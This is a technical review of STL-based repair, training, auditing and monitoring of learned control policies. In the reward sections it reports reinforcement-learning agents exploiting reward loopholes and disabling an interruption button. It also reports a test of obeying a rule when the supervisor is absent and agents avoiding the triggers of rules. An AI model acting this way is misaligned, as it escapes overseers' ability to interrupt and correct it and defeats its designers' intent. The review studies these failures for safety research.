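Training only on failures worked poorly. The walking robot failed 145 times afterward, up from about 41 before, because the new policy never learned the behaviour that had kept the original safe elsewhere. Training on both kinds of run worked better but took longer. For the walking robot, it took 8 million steps, while the refined policy took 2.8 million, including those used to train the second policy.

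The pendulum result is unclear. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta write that the search found no failures in the refined policies, but their table lists 89 failures for the pendulum. The policy trained with a penalty has the same number, so the 89 may be a copying error.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's scoring rule can also classify safe states as violations. One example requires a lunar lander below 5 metres to have an angle of at least −0.5. They score this by adding the height minus 5 to the angle plus 0.5, and treat a negative total as a violation. An upright lander at 1 metre is safe, but its score is −4 + 0.5 = −3.5. Taking the larger of the two numbers would give 0.5, which has the correct sign. They rescale the variables in such cases, but a sum can still have the wrong sign after rescaling. If they used this rule in the experiment, some of the lander's failures may have been false alarms.

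Their method also cannot handle requirements about timing, such as "return to the safe range within ten seconds".

### Training ships on difficult encounters

Under traffic rules at sea, a ship that has to give way must change course noticeably within a set time and remove the risk of collision within twice that time. In *Falsification-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Motion Planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) wrote these rules in signal temporal logic and used counterexamples throughout training instead of repairing a finished policy. At regular intervals, an evolutionary search looked for rule-abiding movements of a second ship that made the current policy break a rule. These encounters became training scenarios.

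The rules apply only when two ships meet. This complicates the search, because a run in which the ships never come near each other satisfies the rules automatically and can get a high score. The researchers therefore scored the encounter and the response separately. The search first steers the ships into an encounter, then tries to lower the score of the response. The researchers also converted most margins into rough times, for example by dividing a distance by the ship's top speed, so that distances, angles and speeds could be compared.

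The experiment compared this with ordinary training on random scenarios and tested both on 10,000 new random scenarios. Compliance rose from 93 to 96 per cent when ships crossed paths, from 96 to 98 per cent when they met head-on and from 78 to 94 per cent when one overtook the other. The wide variation in overtaking results between the five training runs also fell sharply.

In the journal version, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026) used ten training runs and three search methods. They also tested the policies on scenarios that the search produced during training. The table shows the results for the evolutionary search. The other two methods gave similar results.

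| | Random scenarios, ordinary training | Random scenarios, training with counterexamples | Searched scenarios, ordinary training | Searched scenarios, training with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches its goal | 75.1% | 45.6% | 30.6% | 27.4% |
| Gets into an encounter | 21.0% | 37.6% | 66.1% | 49.8% |
| Obeys the rules in encounters | 78.3% | 90.0% | 35.9% | 73.3% |
| Obeys the rules in all scenarios | 95.7% | 96.3% | 57.6% | 86.8% |

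Training with counterexamples improved the ship's behaviour in encounters, including in random scenarios that the search had not produced. But the ship also got into encounters almost twice as often in the random scenarios, so the share of them with a violation fell only from 4.3 to 3.7 per cent, less than the variation between training runs. The improvement was much clearer in the difficult scenarios, where violations fell from 42.4 to 13.2 per cent.

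The policy also reached its goal much less often in random scenarios. Müller and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between following the rules and heading for the goal. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, because ordinary training used the same kind of random scenarios. In the searched scenarios, the two policies reached their goals about equally often.

Training with counterexamples made violations less common, but the policy still broke a rule in about one encounter in ten.

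### How much the counterexamples contribute

A repaired policy has had more training than the original, and that alone might remove some failures. König and colleagues separated the effect of extra training from the effect of the counterexamples in their experiments with decision-tree policies. Their verifier returns sets of states that break the requirement. Training from those states would be pointless because the violation has already happened, so their method, VESPA, traces each set back in time and starts half of the new training runs from the earlier states. The other half start from ordinary states, to preserve what the policy already does well.

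The comparison method was identical except that all its training runs started from ordinary states. It also verified each new policy and kept it only if the proof was at least as good as before.

On the mountain car task, with a limit of 200 steps, none of the 12 original policies passed verification. Repair produced a policy that provably reached the goal from every starting state in 53 of 60 attempts with counterexamples and 46 of 60 without them. Most of the improvement therefore came from extra training and repeated verification.

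On CartPole, counterexamples mainly made repair faster. The original policies were provably safe for 63.8 steps on average. Two rounds of repair with counterexamples raised this to at least 85.1 steps, while repair without them took ten rounds to reach that level. The final averages were at least 92.7 steps with counterexamples and 85.2 without. The verifier could not prove any policy safe for all 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory.

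### Protecting starting states that are already safe

A repair can fix one part of a policy and break another, because the same network weights control its behaviour in every state. If a repair fixes 100 failing starting states and breaks 40 safe ones, the average satisfaction rate rises and can hide the new danger to people who relied on the policy being safe from those 40 states.

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, make it a condition that no starting state with a safety proof may lose it. They divide the starting states into small regions and run a verifier on each. Regions that pass get protection, and regions with at least one failing sample need repair. Simulated annealing then makes random changes to the network's weights to increase

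average score in the failing region + λ · average logarithm of the scores in the protected regions.

λ sets the weight given to protection. The logarithm penalizes protected runs that come close to failure. A score of 1 contributes 0, 0.1 contributes −2.3 and 0.01 contributes −4.6. The method also rejects any change that gives a protected sample a negative score. It repairs the regions closest to success first and protects each one after repairing it. The search needs no derivatives, so exploding gradients are not a problem.

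Lu and colleagues tested the method on the mountain car and on an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. They divided the vehicle's starting states into 2,000 regions. The repair kept every existing proof on both tasks. It fixed 81.4 per cent of the failing regions for the underwater vehicle, but only 23.5 per cent for the mountain car. The other methods they tested included further reinforcement learning, imitation of a safe controller and a safety filter that overrides dangerous actions. None of them repaired additional regions without losing some existing proofs.

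A region counted as fixed if 100 sampled starting states no longer produced a failure, even if the verifier could not prove it safe. The evidence for repaired regions is therefore sometimes weaker than for protected ones. The search also uses samples to protect regions, so the final check could in principle fail to prove a protected region safe again, although this did not happen in either test. Smaller regions would protect more of the safe states, but doubling the number of regions can quadruple the running time.

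*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) also measures both effects, with separate figures for unsafe scenarios that became safe and safe scenarios that stayed safe, across 1,708 simulated driving scenarios. The edited policy estimates whether the car can still recover from its current state and intervenes more often in the scenarios that were originally unsafe. A policy trained by reinforcement learning specifically for safety repaired 45.5 per cent of the unsafe scenarios, fewer than the edited policy.

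### Changing only the actions that lead to failure

If a policy consists of separate parts, a developer can change one without affecting the others. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) covers controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. Its method, ReachECO, replaces the actions in selected cells and leaves the rest of the controller unchanged.

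The cell in which a failure occurs is often the wrong one to change. A car that is about to hit the car in front may already be going too fast to stop. ReachECO looks for a different action that would keep the car safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and tries again, looking one step further ahead. Preventing two failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for a set of actions that prevents every failure. ReachECO then verifies the new controller from the earliest step that the changes affect.

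Kresse and colleagues proved that this loop ends if the numbers of cells, actions and steps are finite and the solver finds a solution whenever one exists. It ends either with a controller that provably meets the requirement or with the answer "unknown". Methods that retrain a whole network generally have no such guarantee.

In a cruise control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never hit a car travelling ahead at constant speed. It changed the controllers' behaviour in about 13 per cent of cases when given only the definition of a collision, and in 8 per cent when also given the states from which a collision was unavoidable. Given the same extra information, a method that retrained the controllers on their failures changed their behaviour in 97 per cent of cases. Another method, STLGym, used 200,000 further steps of reinforcement learning, but none of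 its controllers was safe in every test run.

A repair can also make a policy easier to prove safe, as happened in a third task, steering a small car. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier could not prove it safe. ReachECO then changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof succeeded. The change is useful to a developer who needs a proof, even though Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether those cells had contained rare failures or the verifier's estimates had been too cautious.

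ReachECO has so far worked only on systems with few state variables. A fine grid over many variables would have far too many cells, and looking many steps ahead is slow.

### The effect on reward

Repair does not always reduce reward. In Kresse and colleagues' cruise control task, the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, probably because collisions had lowered the original controllers' reward. On the mountain car, the reward of König and colleagues' policies rose from 84 to 92, with or without counterexamples. Reaching the goal was both the task and the requirement, so the two did not conflict.

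On CartPole, the average reward fell from 496 to 423 with counterexamples and to 477 without them, although the requirement and the reward again matched. König and colleagues suspect this happened because the repair trained the policy on runs of 200 steps, while the reward was measured over 500, so the training did little to keep the policy stable after step 200. A developer can avoid this by training for the full length of the task, even if the proof covers only part of it.

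A loss of reward is harder to avoid when the requirement conflicts with the task, as it can for ships. The safety score alone does not measure this loss. For example, a delivery robot that never leaves its dock can satisfy "always keep half a metre away from obstacles" by a large margin. Adding "eventually reach the customer" to the specification gives that robot a negative score, and the repair then has to preserve deliveries as well as safe distances.

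## Training experiments that use the score as a reward

A developer can train a policy on the score from the start instead of repairing a finished policy, so that runs with larger margins earn more reward. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) proposed this as an answer to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what its designer wanted. In two comparisons, training on such scores was faster and produced better policies than training on hand-written rewards.

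The exact score of a single run proves the same thing however the policy was trained. But training maximises the average reward over many runs, and that reward usually only approximates the score. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) warns that a higher average reward need not mean better satisfaction if the reward does not reliably reflect the requirement. Even if the reward equals the exact score, its average can rise while the policy fails more often.

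### Turning one score into many rewards

Standard training methods need a reward at each step that depends only on the current state and action, but an STL score depends on a stretch of the run. Suppose a robot has to visit A and then B, and is now halfway between them. It should head for B if it has already been to A, but its position alone doesn't show whether it has.

One remedy is to add recent history to the state. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates the length of run a formula depends on by adding the end times of its nested time windows, so □[0,10] ◇[1,3] (x ≥ 0) needs 13 seconds. At ten samples per second and six numbers per sample, the policy would need about 780 numbers as input at every step.

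Another remedy is to reward only requirements that cover a short time. *Video2STL* (2026) scores these over a window of recent steps and divides each score by a typical value, so that no requirement dominates because of its units. However, a short window cannot cover a task that takes the whole run.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a program that runs alongside the environment, tracks progress through the task and gives the reward. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use STL formulas to decide when the machine moves to its next state. In one task, an agent has to pick up a key and then open a door. The machine's three states are "no key", "key" and "door open", and the policy takes the current state as input, along with the agent's surroundings. On a 12 by 12 grid, these policies averaged a reward of 0.98,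 compared with 0.20 for standard training.

In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) add clocks to reward machines so that they cover all of STL. For example, if a robot must return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit to a target, the machine starts a clock at the visit instead of storing 30 past positions. The machine counts a condition as partly true near its boundary, which encourages larger margins. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that if a policy's expected return reaches the maximum of 1, the policy satisfies the specification with probability 1.

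The experiments used a cart-pole and four simulated robot arms and hands. In each task, a position had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3, while always staying between −6 and 6. A harder version added the 30-step deadline for returning to the centre. The baselines trained on the STL score and either received 5, 50 or 500 past values or used a neural network with its own memory.

Without the deadline, the reward machines soon reached a satisfaction rate of 100 per cent, and the baselines came close on only one of the robot arms. With the deadline, the baselines did much worse, while the reward machines stayed at or near the best possible rate. The experiment changed both the memory and the reward, so it does not show how much each contributed. Bozkurt and colleagues also removed the environments' own rewards, so the results do not show how much meeting the specification would reduce task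 performance.

### Tubes around a safe path

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid memory by planning ahead. They first calculate a "tube", a region that moves and changes size over time, such that every trajectory that stays inside it satisfies the formula. The policy then needs only the current state and the time. For a round tube with radius r(t), the reward is proportional to

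r(t) − distance from the tube's centre.

If the radius is 1 metre, a robot 0.4 metres from the centre gets 0.6 and a robot 1.2 metres away gets −0.2.

The tube limits the policy to one way of meeting the specification. In one test, a spacecraft had to pass through either of two separate regions between seven and eight seconds after the start. A single connected tube can go through only one of them, even if a disturbance later makes the other easier to reach.

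For box-shaped tubes, Jagabathula and colleagues add up the margins for each quantity in the state. As with other sums of margins, the total can be positive even when one quantity is outside its limits.

In their cart-pole test, the cart briefly left the tube during the two seconds when it was supposed to be in a target region. They regard the policy's recovery as an advantage over controllers that break down at the boundary, but acknowledge that leaving the tube could cause a collision. Leaving the tube does not always violate the formula, so the run's exact STL score would be needed to determine whether it did. The paper shows example trajectories for its three test systems but no satisfaction rates.

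### Rewarding the change in score

The reward can also be the change in score from one step to the next. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, do this for temporal behaviour trees, which combine STL formulas into tasks that happen in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. If Φₜ is the score of the run up to step t, the basic reward without discounting is

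rₜ = α (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁),

where α sets the scale. Suppose a robot has to come within 0.3 metres of its charger, and its distances at four successive steps are 2.0, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.2 metres. The scores so far are −1.7, −0.9, −0.4 and 0.1. With α = 1, the rewards are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. They add up to 1.8, the difference between the last score and the first, so the robot gets feedback during the run and the total still depends on the final score.

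This works less well for "always", because later steps cannot undo a violation. In run B, from the earlier example of a robot that had to stay half a metre from an obstacle, the margins were 2.5, 0.7, −0.1, 0.4 and 1.1. The lowest margin so far is 2.5, then 0.7, then −0.1 for the rest of the run, so the rewards are −1.8, −0.8, 0 and 0. After the violation, the robot's reward is 0 whether it moves away or stays where it is.

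Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty of β times the size of the violation at every step where a safety condition fails. With β = 0.5, run B loses 0.05 for its one bad step. If the robot had stayed at 0.4 metres for ten steps, it would have lost 0.5. They also add a term that rewards progress on each of several parallel tasks, which addresses the masking problem that Varnai and Dimarogonas described.

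### Results on six tasks

The experiments used a grid world and a continuous world in which a point accelerates towards a target. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner trained 20 policies per method and task, each for two million steps, and ran each policy 100 times. Their full method also uses a curriculum, which trains the policy on the parts of a task before the whole. The table compares the full method's average satisfaction rate with the rates of three of their five baselines.

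| Task | Full method | STL score as reward, no curriculum | Reward only for success | Automaton-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: reach red | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grid: reach red, then blue | 100% | 100% | 2% | 95% |
| Grid: red, then blue, three times | 99% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Grid: reach red and avoid obstacles | 85% | 74% | 38% | 45% |
| Continuous: reach a target | 100% | 100% | 24% | 70% |
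| Continuous: reach a target and avoid hazards | 64% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

Frequent feedback from the score made the sequence and repetition tasks learnable, and the curriculum did not improve results on them. The curriculum did help on the two tasks that combined a goal with a safety requirement, but even the full method often failed on these.

The policies varied widely around the 64 per cent average. Eight of the 20 satisfied the specification in at least 90 per cent of runs, two never satisfied it, and the other ten were in between. A developer who trained only one policy could have got any of these results.

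On this task, removing the penalty reduced the satisfaction rate to zero. Removing only the curriculum gave a rate of 37 per cent. The rate also depended on the size of the penalty: it was 20 per cent with β = 0.1 and 72 per cent with β = 1. On the grid, the penalty had no effect because a collision ended the run before the penalty could apply.

### Why a high mean score does not mean a policy is safe

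Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove a link between the reward and the probability of satisfaction. Let U be α times the final score plus all the penalties, which are zero or negative. If a run violates the specification, U is at most zero. If it satisfies the specification, U is at most some maximum U*. The average of U therefore cannot exceed U* times the probability of satisfaction. When U* is positive, dividing by it gives

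P(specification satisfied) ≥ average U / U*.

U* is the highest value any possible run could reach. Using the highest value seen in tests instead could make the bound too high. The average must also come from enough runs to be reliable.

Even when both numbers are exact, the bound can be very loose. Suppose a robot in gusty weather can take either of two passages. In a narrow, sheltered one, it always meets the specification with a margin of 0.1. In a wide, exposed one, it has a margin of 1.0 in 90 per cent of runs, but in the other 10 per cent a gust pushes it into violation by 0.5. With α = 1 and no extra penalty, the averages are:

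Sheltered: 0.1

Exposed: 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85

Training on the mean score favours the exposed passage, although only the sheltered one is always safe. If U* is 1, the bound guarantees a satisfaction rate of at least 85 per cent for the exposed passage but only 10 per cent for the sheltered one. The true rates are 90 and 100 per cent respectively.

A large enough penalty can reverse the ranking. With the settings from the main experiments, α = 5 and β = 0.5, the sheltered passage would have the higher average only if the robot spent more than 150 steps at a depth of 0.5 in each failed run.

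The conflict comes from chance. For deterministic environments with finitely many actions, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove that a policy with the highest possible expected return satisfies the specification with probability 1 if almost every starting state allows a run with positive U. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* that training can settle on a worse solution, and that a policy that succeeds on its training data can still fail from new starting states.

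The proof also assumes that the learning algorithm and the reward formula use the same discount. In the main experiments, the algorithm discounted future rewards by 0.5 per cent per step, but the formula used no discount. When Krsmanović and Finkbeiner gave the formula the same discount, so that the algorithm maximised exactly the return in the proof, the satisfaction rate on the continuous hazard task fell from 64 per cent to zero.

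Bozkurt and colleagues maximise the probability of satisfaction instead of the mean score, because a few runs with very large margins can offset frequent violations in the mean. They also report the mean score as a second measure, counting negative scores as zero so that extreme failures do not dominate it. The exposed passage averages 0.9 on that measure, and would do so even if its negative scores were a hundred times as far below zero.

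### Treating the specification as a constraint

Constrained training keeps the task reward and the specification apart. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses linear temporal logic, a relative of STL for true-or-false conditions, and gives violations a cost. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while its expected cost stays within a limit d. The method combines the two in a Lagrangian:

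expected return − λ (expected cost − d)

The multiplier λ sets the penalty for a violation. In Lagrangian training, λ typically rises while the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. With a fixed penalty such as β, the developer has to guess the right value in advance.

If each failed run counts as 1 and d is 0.01, the limit allows one failure in 100 runs. The exposed passage breaks this limit and the sheltered one meets it, whatever their margins. The paper also sets a maximum for λ, which can be too low. Suppose an unsafe shortcut raises the average return by 2 and the failure probability by 0.1. The shortcut increases the penalized return as long as λ is below 20, so training with a maximum of 10 would always favor it.

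The paper adds the costs of several requirements together with fixed weights and applies one limit to the total. A policy can then break one requirement more often if it breaks another less often. A separate limit for each requirement would prevent this.

Such methods aim for a safe policy by the end of training, but the policy may break the rules many times before then. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) points out that violations on a real robot can interrupt learning and require human help. Other methods therefore enforce the specification at every step of training. Liu and colleagues build barrier functions into the controller, both in training and in use, so that it chooses only actions compatible with the formula. Their method needs a model of the system and excludes "until", "or" and nested time operators. It also needs at least one action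 at each step that meets all the constraints. There may be none if, for example, a car would have to brake harder than it can. Their training therefore rewards the controller both for a high STL score and for keeping such actions available.

### When task reward and specification conflict

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) compared satisfaction and return in environments small enough to calculate both exactly. One set of policies trained only on the task reward. Another received a reward only if the finished run satisfied the formula. A third also received intermediate rewards for progress through the formula. The table shows how many training runs produced a policy that satisfied the formula as often as possible.

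| Environment | Task reward | Reward at the end | With intermediate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal without disabling an interruption button | at most 3 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Reach gold without drinking whisky | 27 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Obey a rule when the supervisor is absent | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Visit colours in order, avoiding walls and repeated bomb contact | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |

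In the first environment, the task reward favoured disabling the button, and 47 of 50 policies did so. The other three left the button alone and satisfied the formula in half of their runs, which was the best possible rate because a random interruption can stop the agent before it reaches the goal. A satisfaction rate is therefore easier to interpret next to the highest rate any policy could achieve.

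Task return also conflicted with the specification for a water-tank controller. The policy with the highest possible task return often broke the specification, while policies trained on the specification almost always satisfied it but had lower task returns. In the whisky environment, the best policy for the task reward was also safe, and training longer on that reward was enough to find it.

Bacchiani proves that the intermediate rewards do not change which policies are optimal. These rewards helped on the last two tasks only because they made it easier to find a policy that satisfies the specification.

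### Policies that exploit the reward

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues describe a clear case of a policy exploiting its reward. A cart-pole had to go to region A on the left, then to region B on the right, and stay there. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 for each step in B. Some policies went to A and stayed on the left, collecting 2 per step. They earned about 800 in total, while successful policies earned about 3,000.

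The researchers wrote a formula to detect this behaviour:

◇[100,200] □[0,300] (x < 0)

The formula is true if the cart stays left of the centre for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. When the researchers ended each episode as soon as the formula became true, all ten training runs produced policies that earned about 3,000. The formula covers only the loophole they had noticed. A cart that stopped just right of the centre, short of B, would not trigger it and could still collect 2 per step.

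A policy can also satisfy a formula without facing the situation that part of the formula describes. In one of Bacchiani's tests, an agent on a frozen lake had to reach a goal and avoid holes. If it stepped on a certain square, it also had to visit a reset square later. Two routes of eight moves reached the goal. One used both squares, and the other avoided the first, so the reset rule never applied to that route. Both routes had the same return and satisfied the formula.

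Bacchiani tests whether the rule mattered in a run by checking whether the run would still satisfy the formula if a reset were impossible. Policies rewarded only at the end left the rule unused more often than comparable policies did, by an average of 24 percentage points. Policies with intermediate rewards left it unused 16.5 points less often. In a taxi task, every policy avoided the situation that would have required a maintenance visit.

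Avoiding the trigger is a good solution when the policy's own actions are the only thing that can cause it. If something else can cause it, such as a battery that drains faster in the cold, the satisfaction rate does not show how the policy would respond to the trigger.

### Evaluating a policy trained on its own score

As with planned runs, a developer should judge a finished policy by the exact score, whatever the training reward was. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner count the runs with a positive score, and Bozkurt and colleagues apply the same STL score to every method, including those trained on a different reward. However, a developer cannot use the exact score to detect a mistake in the formula.

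A second formula can sometimes expose policies that exploit a loophole in the training formula. In a simulated highway task, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues trained with formulas covering at most ten steps and evaluated with formulas covering 100 steps. One training formula detected when the car had been out of the right-hand lane for ten steps, while the evaluation formula checked whether the car eventually stayed in that lane for 15 steps. In the cart-pole task, "eventually reach B" would expose the policies that stayed on the left, even if nobody had thought of that loophole. A second formula helps most if its author starts from the purpose of the task, because a reworded version of the first formula would repeat its mistakes.

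When a policy has avoided the situations that trigger part of the specification, it needs to be tested under new conditions. Bacchiani recommends scenarios that force the trigger to occur. For example, a tester could start the frozen-lake agent on the square that requires a reset and check whether it then moves to the reset square. These runs show what the policy does in that situation but don't measure how often it fails in normal use.

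Removing a rule and retraining is a less reliable way to test whether the rule influenced the policy. Bacchiani proves that if some policy always satisfies the full formula, that policy is also optimal for the weaker formula without the rule, both with a reward at the end and with the intermediate rewards. If the two trained policies differ, training may have found different members of the same set of optimal policies. Bacchiani also screened 4,526 parts of 173 published specifications for more basic problems with this test, and only 631 passed.

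Bacchiani avoided the problem by comparing incompatible requirements, training 50 frozen-lake policies to visit the trigger square and 50 to avoid it. Both groups could earn the same task return. Every policy learned to meet its own requirement, so the specification influenced the behaviour.

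## Audits by outsiders and monitoring during operation

Scoring a run requires only its trajectory. A regulator or customer can therefore check a learned policy by scoring recorded runs or following a run in progress, even though they often cannot look inside the network or choose every test.

### Scoring recorded runs for a regulator

*SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between a regulator and a developer. The regulator translates safety rules into STL, scores recorded runs against each rule and reports the results. The developer then changes the reward and retrains the policy. They repeat this until compliance reaches the desired threshold. A 2026 revision renamed the method ROVER.

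For each rule, the regulator reports how many runs complied, along with these figures:

- The sum of all scores, which is meant to show how well the policy does overall.
- The worst score, which shows the most severe violation.
- The average score of the runs that broke the rule, which the revision added.

Sanano and colleagues tested the method on a policy that drives in the game Mario Kart and on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. They recorded 100 runs of each policy before and after retraining. After the first audit of the driving policy, the developers added a penalty for speeding, increased the penalty for leaving the track and put less weight on fast laps. For the robot, they penalised jerky turning and increased the penalty for being close to obstacles. The table shows the 2025 results before and after retraining.

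| Rule | Runs that complied | Sum of scores | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: stay below the speed limit | 30 → 83 | −13 → 1,008 | −12 → −10 |
| Car: return to the track within 60 steps | 8 → 99 | −1,740 → 80 | −19 → −19 |
| Car: finish a lap within 1,100 steps | 86 → 100 | 86 → 100 | 0 → 1 |
| Robot: end sharp turns within 50 steps | 9 → 36 | −1.43 → −0.45 | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18 → 54 | −39.6 → −13.87 | −1.65 → −0.88 |
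| Robot: move away from obstacles within 50 steps | 45 → 67 | 2.05 → 10.09 | −0.23 → −0.23 |

Compliance improved on all six rules, but the worst score improved on only three. The revised paper gives the average rise in compliance as 43.8 per cent, meaning percentage points, but this appears to be wrong. The revision's tables show rises of 53, 91, 8, 27, 36 and 22 points, which average 39.5. The average is 43.8 only if the rise for sharp turns is 53 points, as in one caption, instead of 27, as in the table.

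Unlike König and colleagues' work on repair, the experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the audit from that of extra training. Sanano and colleagues describe the original robot policy as not well trained, and it then received a few hundred more training episodes.

They also ran both robot policies on a physical TurtleBot3, at half speed in an enclosure 2.5 metres square. The original policy often failed to reach the goal. The retrained policy reached it, but turned more often than in simulation. The revision reports a 27 per cent gain for the physical robot but gives no counts for that test, and the gain on sharp turns in simulation was also 27 points. The physical test is therefore better treated as a demonstration than as a measurement.

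### What a sum of scores hides

A sum, like an average, lets good runs offset bad ones. Before retraining, the robot broke the obstacle rule in 55 of 100 runs, yet the sum for that rule was positive. After retraining, the car's sum for the speed limit was 1,008, although it still sped in 17 runs.

The scale problem also makes sums for different rules hard to compare. The original car broke the track rule in 92 runs and the original robot broke the turning rule in 91, but the sums were −1,740 and −1.43. A developer who started with the rule that had the lowest sum would be choosing mainly by the units.

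Some of the scores only distinguish a pass from a fail. The track results fit a score of 1 for every compliant run and −19 for every violation. Before retraining, 8 compliant runs and 92 violations give 8 − 92 × 19 = −1,740. Afterwards, 99 compliant runs and one violation give 99 − 19 = 80. The worst score of −19 therefore does not show whether the car left the track for two seconds or for most of the lap. On the lap rule, a failed run scored 0, which means barely satisfying the rule under the paper's definition.

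The average score of violating runs avoids the offsetting problem, but it can get worse when a policy improves. Suppose three runs break a rule, with scores of −0.1, −0.1 and −2, for an average of −0.73. If retraining removes the two mild violations, the average falls to −2.

Combining all the rules into a single score would need weights. These depend on how much importance the regulator gives to, say, a speeding car compared with a slow lap, so they cannot be calculated from the runs. The 2025 paper left weighting to future work, and the revision reports neither weights nor combined scores. Reporting the number of violations and the worst score for each rule separately avoids the need for weights.

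Recorded runs also provide little evidence about conditions they do not contain. The retrained car broke the track rule in one of 100 runs, but all the driving runs used one track with no opponents, so the resulting 4.7 per cent bound on its failure rate applies only to those conditions. Sanano and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality and coverage of the runs, and that it may not suit rules about situations that rarely or never occur in them. A regulator can at least count how often each situation occurred to see which rules the runs tested.

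### Scoring a run before it ends

While a run is in progress, the margins for future steps are unknown. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) replaces the single score with an interval that contains every score the finished run could have. Past margins enter the calculation as known numbers, and each future margin as the range between the lowest and highest values possible for its condition. The usual minimum and maximum rules apply to the lower and upper ends separately, while "not" reverses the signs and swaps the ends.

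Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from an obstacle for three steps and come within 0.3 metres of a charger during at least one of them. Both distances can range from 0 to 5 metres, so at any future step the obstacle margin lies between −0.5 and 4.5, and the charger margin between −4.7 and 0.3.

| After step | Distance to obstacle | Distance to charger | "Always" part | "Eventually" part | Whole formula |
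|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.5 to 0.9 | −0.7 to 0.3 | −0.7 to 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.5 to 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The verdict is final once the interval is entirely above or entirely below zero. Until then, the monitor reports what *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls "unknown". In this example, the verdict stays unknown until the last step because the robot could still hit the obstacle. If the robot had been 0.4 metres from the obstacle at step 1, the interval would have become −0.5 to −0.1, and the violation would have been certain one step before the end.

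This kind of monitor is useful for stopping simulations early. In most of Deshmukh and colleagues' experiments, it saved 10 to 20 per cent of simulation time, and the extra calculation added less than 1 per cent. It also needs little memory for simple rules such as "always stay safe", for which it stores only the lowest score so far. But it is a poor warning system, because it reports a violation only once the violation is unavoidable.

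Knowing how the robot moves narrows the interval. If the robot in the table can move at most one metre per step, it will be at least 0.7 metres from the obstacle at step 2. The interval after step 1 is then 0.1 to 0.3, and the monitor can classify the run as safe one step early.

### Forecasting the rest of a run

A predictive monitor forecasts the next states and allows for errors in the forecast. Conformal prediction on recorded runs sets the size of this allowance, as in the sampling studies. If the monitor forecasts a distance of 0.8 metres and the allowance is 0.2, it allows for a distance as low as 0.6. It raises an alarm when the lowest score consistent with the forecast and its allowance is zero or negative. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2025) predicts future states from past ones even when both the system and its controller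 are unknown.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, a case study from February 2026, uses such a monitor to override a policy instead of only warning about it. The policy sets the throttle of a simulated F-16, and the airspeed must be close to a target in the last seconds of each run. At each step, the system forecasts the airspeed for the next 0.6 seconds and, if possible, chooses a throttle setting that keeps the worst-case score positive. The study compares the monitored policy with the policy alone and with a simple filter that limits how fast the throttle can change.

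In normal conditions, the policy alone, the filter and the predictive system all met the requirement in every run. The hardest test had a different aerodynamic model, a throttle limit, sensor noise, delays, a sudden change of target speed and a permitted error of 2 per cent instead of 5. In that test, the policy alone succeeded in 60 per cent of runs, the filter in 75 per cent and the predictive system in 95 per cent. The filter and the predictive system had the same mean score, 0.017, although the filter broke the requirement more often.

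These percentages come from 20 runs each, so they represent 12, 15 and 19 successes. The improvement over the policy alone is probably real, but chance could explain the four-run difference between the predictive system and the filter. With one failure in 20 runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 22 per cent.

The conformal bound does not support the study's claim of a strong probabilistic guarantee. The allowance covers the error of a one-step forecast only 70 per cent of the time, and the calibration runs came from normal conditions. The algorithm can enlarge the allowance for other conditions, but the study does not report whether it did so or by how much. The caution also slowed the response to a change of target speed. In normal conditions, the airspeed settled in 2.3 seconds with the policy alone, 4.7 with the filter and 6.3 with the predictive system.

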